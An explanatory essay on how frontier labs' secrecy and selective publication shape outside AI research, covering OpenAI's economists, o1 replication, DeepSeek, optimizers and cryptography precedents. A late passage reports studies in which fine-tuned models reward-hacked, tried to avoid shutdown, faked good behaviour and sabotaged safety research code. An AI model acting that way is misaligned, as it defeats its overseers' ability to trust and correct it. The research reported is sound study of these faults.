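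AI research differs from drug trials in several ways that limit the comparison. The FDA receives the plan of a drug trial before the trial starts, so a company can't hide the trial or quietly change what it was meant to measure. No regulator keeps a similar record of AI experiments, many of which are just an afternoon's work and a chart in a chat channel. It would often be hard to say what counts as one experiment.

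Drug companies and frontier labs also have different motives for withholding results. A drug company with a patent wants doctors to know about its successes, so it mostly has reason to hide failures. A frontier lab may also hide its best results, which could make its research look less impressive than it is. The antidepressant figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI papers mislead, or even in which direction.

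The 2008 study could not determine whether the bias arose because authors and companies had failed to submit papers or because journals had turned them down. The same uncertainty exists at an AI lab.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Selective release is especially hard to prove when a company can explain its publication decisions as a change of priorities. In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that four anonymous sources told the magazine that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left out of frustration. An unnamed economist who had worked with OpenAI alleged that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

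Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, resigned in September 2025. His parting message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other outlets made this sound stronger. Landymore, for example, paraphrased it as the team acting like OpenAI's "propaganda arm". Saying that a team feels torn between two roles is a milder complaint than saying it has given up research.

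Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded on Slack soon after Cunningham left. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". He argued that it should therefore "build solutions" as well as publish research.

Kwon's memo fits either explanation. A company could reasonably want to offer a retraining scheme along with a forecast of job losses. But if economists can't publish a problem until they have a solution, the problems nobody knows how to solve will stay unpublished longest, and those may be the most serious.

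OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. eWeek presents this as a denial that OpenAI suppresses research, but the statement it quotes is about what the team studies, and a team can study more subjects and still release its results selectively.

The team's place in the company gives some reason for suspicion. Its economists had belonged to a group led by Miles Brundage, which OpenAI broke up in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that they would move to Chatterji. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes as an expert in damage control. Lehane manages OpenAI's relations with governments, so he has authority over research that could strain them. None of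 these accounts says that Lehane stopped a paper.

Brundage had complained about publishing limits before the economists did. When he left OpenAI, he wrote that people there reviewed its output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, though he accepted that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry.

Suppression differs from a change of priorities in that it depends on what a study finds. Suppose an economist at OpenAI completes two equally good studies, one showing that AI raises wages and the other that it destroys jobs. If the company had lost interest in labour markets, it would shelve both, but if it were suppressing bad news, it would release only the first.

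Investigators would need to know when a project ended. A manager who cancels a study before anyone has seen the results can't be reacting to them, although she may have guessed them. Successive drafts would also help, as they did when Reuters examined Google's reviews in 2020. It would also matter whether economists who left could finish their studies elsewhere with public data. The accounts of WIRED's report don't identify a particular paper that OpenAI refused to release, so outsiders can't apply any of these tests.

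The tone of the team's published work is weak evidence of selective release. In September 2025 OpenAI released a report, led by Chatterji, on how people use ChatGPT, and presented it as proof that the product creates economic value. Cunningham had worked on this subject, according to his staff page at METR, the nonprofit where he now works (*Tom Cunningham*). The team also reported that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. These findings suit OpenAI, but an independent team might also have had little bad news to report. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) noted that unemployment in rich countries had hardly changed since the launch of ChatGPT, and cited a survey in which only 11% of leading economists expected AI to raise it substantially over the next decade.

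Talking about job losses doesn't necessarily hurt a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has warned repeatedly that AI could automate large parts of office work. His critics in the White House called these warnings a strategy to win favourable regulation.

OpenAI has since published on AI's effect on jobs. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, sorted by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. The full report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. *The “How” and “Why”*, the economics team's post about how it chooses its topics, lists layoffs among the effects the team measures. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* reports that OpenAI also announced a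 programme to support independent economists.

These publications make it hard to argue that OpenAI now avoids the subject of jobs. They are less useful for judging what happened in 2025, because the criticism gave the company a new reason to publish on the subject. OpenAI also posted the jobs study under "Global Affairs", which Lehane runs. The reports are good evidence that some economists found the limits frustrating enough to leave, but they don't establish that OpenAI withheld a finding because of its conclusion.

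### Counting safety papers

Counting papers is one way to avoid relying on anonymous sources. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that suited it best.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
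| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) | 19 |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking behaviour | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Models that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Small demonstrations of deception and similar faults | 1 |
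| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

The counts are more than two years old and cover only what the labs chose to release. Delaney and colleagues call the unreleased work a potentially significant limitation. They point out that safety research can also make a model more capable, which gives a lab a commercial reason to withhold it. Work may also go unpublished because governments worry about foreign rivals or because some researchers don't want to write a paper.

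Release rates probably also differ between subjects. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability work relatively unproblematic to publish, while a paper on robustness may teach attackers how to get around a defence. Suppose, for illustration, that the labs released 80% of their interpretability work and 40% of their robustness work. The 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers would then represent about 24 and 25 pieces of research, so the labs would have done slightly more work on robustness despite publishing about half as much. A funder who used the table to find neglected subjects could easily conclude, wrongly, that the labs were neglecting robustness. To reduce this risk, Delaney and colleagues also examined what labs stand to gain from each kind of research.

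Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, made a broader count, covering 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion to each one's share of the authors. On that basis, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

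Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about what happens after a product reaches the public. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered any of these. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

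The universities' figure shows that academics also wrote little about these risks. They have no employer trying to protect a chatbot's reputation, so selective release can't be the whole explanation. Academics may lack the data, since companies rarely share records of how people use their products. The companies have those records, so a lack of data doesn't explain why they published little.

The companies published relatively less than the universities on some topics and more on others. Misinformation was the subject of about 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. Factual errors and faulty code were the subject of about 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities', which suggests that the companies weren't hiding every kind of flaw. Reducing these mistakes makes a chatbot easier to sell, so a lab has good commercial reasons to study them and can present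 the results as progress.

Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but also that it had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini. That change could have reduced publication without anyone blocking a paper, because researchers working on a product have less time to write. DeepMind's tougher vetting, which became public in 2025, makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't show how much of the fall was due to withheld papers.

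Some of the gaps come from how the researchers counted papers. Their search would miss a study of persuasion if its title and abstract used a different word for persuasion. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and their data omitted an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. They also excluded system cards, the reports that labs issue with new models, although these often discuss risks such as persuasion. A lab that moved its findings from papers to system cards would therefore seem to have stopped studying the subject.

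Even a complete count of published papers would not show why a topic is missing. If a lab has published nothing on whether its chatbot is addictive, it may never have studied the question, it may have studied it and found no problem, or it may have found a problem and kept it quiet. Funding outside research would help in the first case, while the other two require someone to find out which studies the lab has already run.

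## How missing knowledge affects what academics choose to study

Researchers develop taste by making many predictions and finding out which were right. Academics get this feedback from their own experiments, their colleagues and published papers. If the labs that run the largest experiments keep most of their results confidential, academics have to develop their taste without those results.

*Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, by Rush and Ritter, quotes Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he helped develop OpenAI's reasoning model o1, as saying that he and other researchers "simply didn't know" how much a program gains from searching through more possible moves. He says he would have switched to studying search much sooner if he had seen those results at the start of his doctorate. As he describes it, nobody was keeping the results secret, but a result that a lab does keep secret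 has the same effect on everyone outside it.

### How taste goes wrong

Suppose a student has an estimate, e, of the chance that a certain kind of idea will work. After each project he moves it a fifth of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

new e = e + 0.2 × (outcome − e)

The student starts by giving this kind of idea a 50% chance of success, which is correct, and takes on only projects that he gives at least a 35% chance. If his first two projects fail, his estimate drops to 40% and then to 32%, and he abandons that kind of idea. This will happen to one student in four, and since none of them tries again, nothing corrects their estimate. A student whose first two projects succeed also ends up with a wrong estimate, 68%, but he carries on and later failures bring it down, so the errors that last are mostly pessimistic.

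Published results would help students who were unlucky with an idea and dropped it, because they could keep learning about it. Without published results, academics may repeat an experiment that a lab has already seen fail, or give up on an idea that fails in their small models but works in a lab's large ones. They may test a new method against a published one that labs have since improved. They can learn little from a secretive lab's silence, so they may copy what it appears to be doing, judging by its products and announcements, and guess wrong.

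### Guessing how o1 worked

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. According to The Decoder, the company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think in a private chain of thought before answering, and that the model did better on reasoning tasks the longer it thought. OpenAI published a few examples of this reasoning, but not the training method.

In a lecture, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter listed four possible explanations, or "suspects", drawn from conversations with experts, published papers and rumours from social media.

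| Suspect | How it would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | The model writes many solutions and trains on those with the right answer | Simple; good results in earlier research | No evidence that it teaches planning or correction; wasteful search |
| Process rewards | A guide scores each step while the model is writing | Guidance on intermediate steps works | May not be enough for planning; guide and writer must share one chain of thought |
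| Search, as in AlphaZero | The model explores branching solutions and trains on the outcomes | A major success in board games | Costly and complex; OpenAI's comments and rumours pointed away from it |
| Learning to correct | The model trains on failed attempts followed by successful corrections | Teaches correction and planning in a single model | Complex training; little evidence |

A process reward model is trained to judge each step of a solution. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step four, a reward based on the final answer shows only that the attempt failed, whereas a process reward model would mark the first three steps as correct and the fourth as wrong. Outsiders had good reason to suspect that OpenAI's o1 used one, because the company's researchers had reported in 2023 that judging steps worked better than judging final answers. The public record did not show whether OpenAI had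 continued with the idea.

In tree search, a program considers several possible next steps, continues from the promising ones and goes back when a branch fails. Monte Carlo tree search, a version common in game-playing programs, chooses the branch with the highest value of

w/n + α√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the branch, w is how many of those tries succeeded, N is the number of tries at the point where the branches divide, and α sets how adventurous the program is. With α = 1, a branch that succeeded in 6 of 10 tries scores about 1.10, and one that succeeded in 1 of 2 scores about 1.61. The program tries the second branch next, despite its worse record, because it knows less about it.

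Nathan Lambert's changing views show how hard it was to tell which of the suspected methods OpenAI had used for o1. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, his first newsletter post on the model, he thought OpenAI had used some kind of tree search over reasoning steps. By the end of the year he was arguing that it had not. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he explained how OpenAI could have built o1 with reinforcement learning alone, mostly by rewarding correct final answers, and complained that the launch had led people to believe the model used search.

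The main public clue was a chart on which o1's scores rose with the computing power it spent on an answer. Many readers inferred that OpenAI could set the amount of thinking, for example by widening a search. Lambert pointed out that sampling many answers from an ordinary model and sorting them by length could produce the same chart. He learned more from his own team's experiments, in which a model trained on final answers alone for longer than usual had begun to write phrases like "wait, let me check that". He reached his new view before DeepSeek published its method, so outsiders could learn something about o1 without a disclosure.

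### A replication attempt

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) records the first four weeks of an attempt, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, to reproduce o1. The team wanted to publish its failures as well as its successes so that other groups could avoid repeating the failures.

The team began with eight reasoning examples that OpenAI had published. They counted words and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to trace how o1 solved problems. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" suggested that o1 detected mistakes and went back. This reminded the team of tree search, so they built trees of reasoning steps, used process rewards to judge each step, and turned the paths through a tree, including wrong turns, into single long texts for training. With 327 such examples, their model did about 8% better on a mathematics test than one trained only on direct solutions.

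That improvement is some evidence that training on wrong turns helps, but not that OpenAI did the same. In their summary, the team called the method the most crucial part of o1 that they had "successfully decoded". Later in the report, they described their account of how o1 works as a hypothesis they lacked the evidence to verify.

By November the team had found a quicker way, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fine-tuned an open model on tens of thousands of solutions obtained from o1. The new model solved 13 of 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini 21. The one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, but the new model was at least close to it, and the team still didn't know how OpenAI had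 trained o1.

Huang and colleagues warned that other groups were distilling without saying so, which made the field look better at inventing reasoning methods than it was. They also worried that students would learn to collect a strong model's answers instead of working out methods from first principles. Secrecy at one lab had thus encouraged secrecy among the groups trying to copy its work, and students reading those groups' papers could misjudge which methods had worked.

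Some replications of o1 reproduced little more than its chart of scores rising with thinking time. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined a popular technique for controlling how long a model thinks. Researchers cut the model off at a maximum length, or added the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The model's scores rose with thinking time, but Wu found that most of the rise came from the cut-offs, which made the short answers worse. Similarly, a pupil would score higher on an exam with an hour than with ten minutes, even if he had learned nothing new. Models trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, learn to use extra thinking to beat their earlier best scores.

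### DeepSeek publishes its failures

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model with a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had started with an ordinary base model and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format, which simple rules could check. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to think for longer without anyone showing it how. This method is closest to guess and check, the simplest of the four suspected methods.

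DeepSeek also explained why it had given up on process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. With process reward models, staff found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to check whether a step was correct, because models judged unreliably and people were too slow. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, a fault called reward hacking, so the reward model needed expensive retraining.

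Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and DeepSeek could not train one good enough for the system to keep improving from its own searches.

Anyone who had spent the autumn building reasoning trees would have found this useful. If a lab had described these difficulties in September, Qin and colleagues, who had worked on both methods, might have chosen differently or looked for a way around them, and either choice would have been better informed.

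DeepSeek wrote that its failures with process reward models and tree search do not imply that these approaches can't produce good reasoning models. It found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, and that tree search could help a trained model when answering. It objected to the computation they required and the difficulty of using them in large-scale training. Its failures also don't show that OpenAI rejected either method.

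A simple calculation shows how much one failure should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that process rewards can be made to work at scale, and that a competent lab would succeed 40% of the time if they can. After one lab fails, his estimate should fall to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

A second, independent failure would lower it to about 26%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one lab's failure should make a student more cautious without ruling the idea out.

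Later work supports this caution. *DeepSearch* (2025) reported that adding tree search to reinforcement learning improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model was hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek may still be right that this is difficult at scale. But a researcher who dropped tree search in January 2025 would have missed the improvement in small models.

The timing of DeepSeek's attempts also matters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek placed them early in the project without saying whether they came before or after its first success with reinforcement learning. In a later version of its paper, the company wrote that reinforcement learning had also failed at first. Its early models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, became repetitive as their answers grew longer and did not improve on the mathematics test. The method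 worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. If DeepSeek tried tree search only on the small models, their size might explain that failure too.

A university group limited to small models could have run the experiment that led to R1, seen it fail, and sensibly abandoned it. Size doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because DeepSeek reports that a different model with 7 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics, did improve with reinforcement learning. It scored 22.3% on the competition, against 7.9% for the standard version. Whether an academic wrongly dismissed the idea or was early to a major discovery might therefore have depended on which small model they chose.

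DeepSeek's experience is even weaker evidence of what OpenAI did. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition and o1 scored 79.2%, so a lab can reach that level without process rewards. But OpenAI may still have used them, perhaps to produce its first training examples, as Lambert thought possible. OpenAI had more experience with process rewards than DeepSeek, and had not published a comparable list of what it had tried and dropped.

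R1 may not be independent evidence either. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, R1's score is weaker evidence of how well DeepSeek's published method works by itself. The small mathematics model is better evidence, because its developers released it a month before o1 and so could not have trained it on o1's answers.

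### Too little knowledge or too little computing power?

Secrecy is only one possible reason academics choose the wrong research projects. A researcher may know which experiment he needs but be unable to pay for it. To tell these causes apart, one can ask whether he would have chosen differently if a lab had told him its result but given him no more chips, or if it had given him the chips but not the result.

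Research on optimizers is a good place to try this. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training data. Nearly everyone has used AdamW for years, although many papers have claimed that alternatives reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer carefully.

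"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that many earlier papers had compared new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had taken their settings from the recipe that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Suppose that AdamW needs 4 billion tokens to reach a certain loss with the old settings and 2 billion with good ones, while a new optimizer needs 1.8 billion. The new optimizer looks 2.2 times as fast as AdamW with the old settings, but 1.1 times as fast as AdamW with good ones.

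Secrecy does little to explain why new optimizers were compared against poorly tuned baselines. Anyone who could afford to train a small model with a new optimizer could also have tried a few learning rates for the old one. The group that developed the optimizer Soap tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. A lab could have helped the other groups avoid some errors by publishing its current settings, but the Soap group managed without them.

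Model size is a harder problem. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved scores on other tests. Extrapolating from their runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon, one of the best small-scale optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they did not train a model that large. An academic who wants to know whether Muon is worth studying needs either much more computing power or a result disclosed by a lab that has it.

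Even public evidence from large models can be hard to interpret. Kimi K2, a large open model from China, was trained with a variant of the Muon optimizer. Its developers presumably thought the variant was worth using, which seems to conflict with the prediction that Muon's advantage over AdamW disappears in large models. The prediction may be wrong, or the variant may have other benefits at that size. Only a comparable training run with AdamW would settle the question.

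Hardware can also influence which idea looks best. Another group tested optimizers at about the same time and found that AdEMAMix and Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the number of tokens in each batch. The other group appears to have used between one and eight high-end chips, on which small batches are practical. Wen and colleagues had the equivalent of about twelve, with support from Google, and used larger batches. Small batches give noisy signals, which favours optimizers that average the noise away. Two competent academic groups could therefore develop opposite tastes because of the machines they happened to have, and a lab with thousands of chips works at a different scale again.

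### Artificial models and production training

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, usually can't observe the training that produces a commercial model, so they build an artificial version of the fault they want to examine.

Reward hacking is one such fault. A model asked to write a program that passes some tests might alter the tests instead. In August 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues, most of them outside the large labs, published *School of Reward Hacks*. They fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with words that a crude grader rewarded. Some of the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways, for instance by trying to avoid being shut down. A sceptic could object that no company trains its products on a collection of cheating examples.

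Anthropic answered part of this objection in November 2025 with a paper on reward hacking in production training. Its researchers trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training process that they knew it could cheat on. After learning to cheat, the model also pretended to be well behaved and cooperated with fictional criminals. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehavior.

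The outside group had found the general pattern three months earlier, which suggests that artificial experiments can be a good guide to which problems are real. They are a worse guide to how common a problem is and which remedy works in practice. An academic might spend two years on a complicated cure for reward hacking, unaware that a lab has already prevented it with one sentence of instructions. Another might dismiss a danger as an artefact because they have never seen it in a commercial model.

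Anthropic's experiment was partly artificial too. The researchers chose the vulnerable tasks and first told the model how to cheat, either in documents or in the prompt. The tasks are private, so academics can't repeat the experiment on them. The paper gives academics a better idea of what to study, but they have to take its central result largely on trust.

### Two secrets from cryptography

Historians of cryptography can compare what insiders knew with what outsiders believed for two famous secrets, because the people who kept them eventually talked.

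IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its security depends on tables of numbers called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on the design, fully explained how they had chosen the numbers, and some academics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

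Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept this secret because explaining the design would have revealed an attack that worked against many ciphers. The academics who thought the S-boxes looked odd were right that IBM had a hidden reason for choosing them, but the reason was to strengthen the cipher, not to sabotage it as some had suspected.

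Outsiders could have started studying differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years earlier. Some used part of that time to look for a planted weakness that did not exist. Others designed ciphers without knowing what to defend against, and differential cryptanalysis broke one of these, Japan's FEAL, within a few years of its publication in 1987. The insiders got the strong cipher and the advantage over other countries that they wanted, but many people distrusted DES for years. The insiders also went without outside help. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that DES was less well protected against. If academics had been working on such attacks since the 1970s, one of them might have found it earlier.

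The second secret belonged to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. It is as if the recipient handed out open padlocks that anyone could snap shut on a box but only she could unlock. James Ellis at GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ did not disclose their work to the public until December 1997.

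Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. Secrecy therefore delayed outsiders by only a few years, though they had to invent the methods again. In redoing the work, Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and which the British inventors seem to have missed. Public-key methods later protected much of the commerce on the internet.

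GCHQ lost more than the academics did by keeping its discovery of public-key cryptography secret. It made little use of the discovery, which seemed impractical on the computers of the time, and it had no outside researchers to suggest other uses. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson watched other people become famous for the same ideas, and Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ made their work public.

With DES, the secret was a warning that would have changed how people designed ciphers, and lacking it hurt outsiders badly. GCHQ's secret was an invention that outsiders could make for themselves and then improve. A lab's record of failed experiments resembles the DES secret, and a new training method may resemble GCHQ's. Both cases probably make outsiders look too successful, however, because historians can describe them only because someone outside made the same discovery. Historians would not know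 about any discovery that an agency has kept secret and nobody outside has repeated.

### What outsiders gain from ignorance

GCHQ's experience supports the view that academics may benefit from not knowing what the labs know. People who read the same internal results are likely to develop the same research taste and work on the same few promising ideas. A memo about a failed method can discourage everyone in the lab from trying it again, even after models have become large enough for it to work. Outsiders who haven't read the memo may still try it.

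Outsiders benefit from their independence only if they use it to pursue their own ideas. After o1 appeared, many of them tried to guess what OpenAI had done and copy it, so they lacked the lab's knowledge and also lost the benefit of working independently.

Emergent misalignment is a better example. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them at universities and nonprofits, reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They had expected the model to write bad code. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators or saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a chosen set of these questions were malicious. This did not happen when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

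The labs soon followed. In June 2025 OpenAI published a study that linked the effect to patterns inside the model and found that a little further training on good examples could reverse it. Anthropic's November paper on reward hacking built on the same idea. Academics could not have done all of this work, because looking inside GPT-4o requires its weights. But they had chosen the question, which the labs evidently considered worth studying.

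The original experiment needed curiosity and a modest budget, but no knowledge from inside a lab. It did rely on OpenAI's paid service for fine-tuning its models. A lab may also have noticed the effect earlier and kept it quiet, as GCHQ did with its own discovery. The labs' quick response suggests that they found the effect new or at least surprising, though a lab with unpublished results could also have responded quickly.

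Many groups may have independently pursued ideas that labs had already tried and dropped, so Betley's celebrated success doesn't show that ignorance helps researchers on average. Outsiders could also keep most of the benefit of independence if labs published their failures, because a researcher who knows that a method failed, and why, can still try it differently.

### Measuring the bias

No survey or bibliometric study appears to have measured how much missing lab knowledge changes what academics study. Strauss and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues counted which topics appear in published papers, but their counts don't show which topics academics would have chosen with better information. Wen and colleagues measured exaggerated claims and found that most of the exaggeration came from poor tuning.

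Researchers could test directly whether missing feedback makes academics worse at predicting experimental results. Academics would predict the results of experiments that a lab has run but not published, and lab staff with similar experience would predict the results of experiments equally new to them. If the academics did worse, especially if they erred in the same direction, missing feedback would be a likely cause. The lab would have to reveal some of its results to the organisers, which may be why nobody has run such a test.

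Sudden disclosures offer an easier test. Researchers could count the papers on process reward models and tree search in the months before and after January 2025, when DeepSeek reported its failures with both, and compare the change with that for topics DeepSeek did not mention. A sharp fall would suggest that academics had been working on these methods partly because they didn't know about the difficulties. But DeepSeek released a strong model at the same time, and many researchers would have switched to working on that model anyway. To separate the two effects, someone would have to ask researchers why they changed topic.

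## What researchers gain and lose by moving inside

Academics who want to know what the labs have learned can take jobs there. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay over two decades. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

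### Access, computing power and influence

A new employee can read many of the lab's past results almost immediately. If she wonders whether a method failed or nobody tried it, she can search the chat channels or ask the person who ran the experiment. She may still learn nothing if the work belongs to a need-to-know group she hasn't joined.

Universities find it hardest to compete on computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). A researcher inside a lab controls very little of that, but she can test an idea on much larger models than a university could train. If the idea works, the lab may include it in its next big training run, and she finds out within months whether the new model is better.

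She also gets to use unreleased models and read their raw reasoning. Miles Brundage, who led policy teams at OpenAI, thought when he left in October 2024 that there was no large gap between what labs had and what the public could use. By late 2026 Anthropic had kept one model internal for at least 13 weeks, so early access may be worth more now.

Researchers' influence inside a lab is harder to judge. Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, credits his teams with starting the company's programme for outside testers and driving its first system cards. He still called working at OpenAI one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do. In his view, much of the decision-making about frontier AI is up to the companies' staff because regulation doesn't settle it. But an employee can also argue for months without changing anything. Alex Turner, a safety researcher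 at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google's deal to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work, and sought help from Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Turner resigned in June 2026, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

In the Census data, researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

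### Papers, credit and the right to criticise

After the move, the same researchers wrote 65% fewer papers per year, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. They filed over six times as many patents. The drop in papers doesn't show how many results their employers blocked, because many of these researchers took jobs where they weren't expected to write papers.

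A researcher who doesn't publish gets little public credit. This matters less than it used to if she plans to stay in industry, since rival labs compete for people they know worked on a strong model. It matters a lot if she wants to return to a university, where a hiring committee will look for papers and can't read her internal chat posts.

She also loses some freedom to explain her reasons. An insider may be sure that a popular method is a dead end because she has seen it fail in five large runs, but in public she can only say that she is sceptical. People may also discount what she says because of who pays her. Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, but complained that they often dismissed companies' warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype. Economists now face the same suspicion. Between May and the autumn of 2026, Google and Anthropic hired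 three professors who study AI's effect on jobs, and Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* mentions worries that corporate backing could distort their research.

Some of these limits continue after a researcher leaves. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a fixed time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) relays a Business Insider report that DeepMind imposed these clauses on some staff, particularly those working on Gemini, and that some senior researchers had to take a full year of paid leave. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California courts won't enforce them, but DeepMind is based in London, and British law allows them if they are reasonable.

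A non-compete works much like an embargo. The researcher still knows the lab's methods, but they may be out of date by the time she can use them elsewhere. She also loses a year of practice. One former DeepMind employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

DeepMind's British contracts caused another dispute in October 2026, over a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just resigned over Google's military work, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and said it banned criticism for ever. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who left. Google has removed the lifelong term from new hires' contracts but has not changed existing ones.

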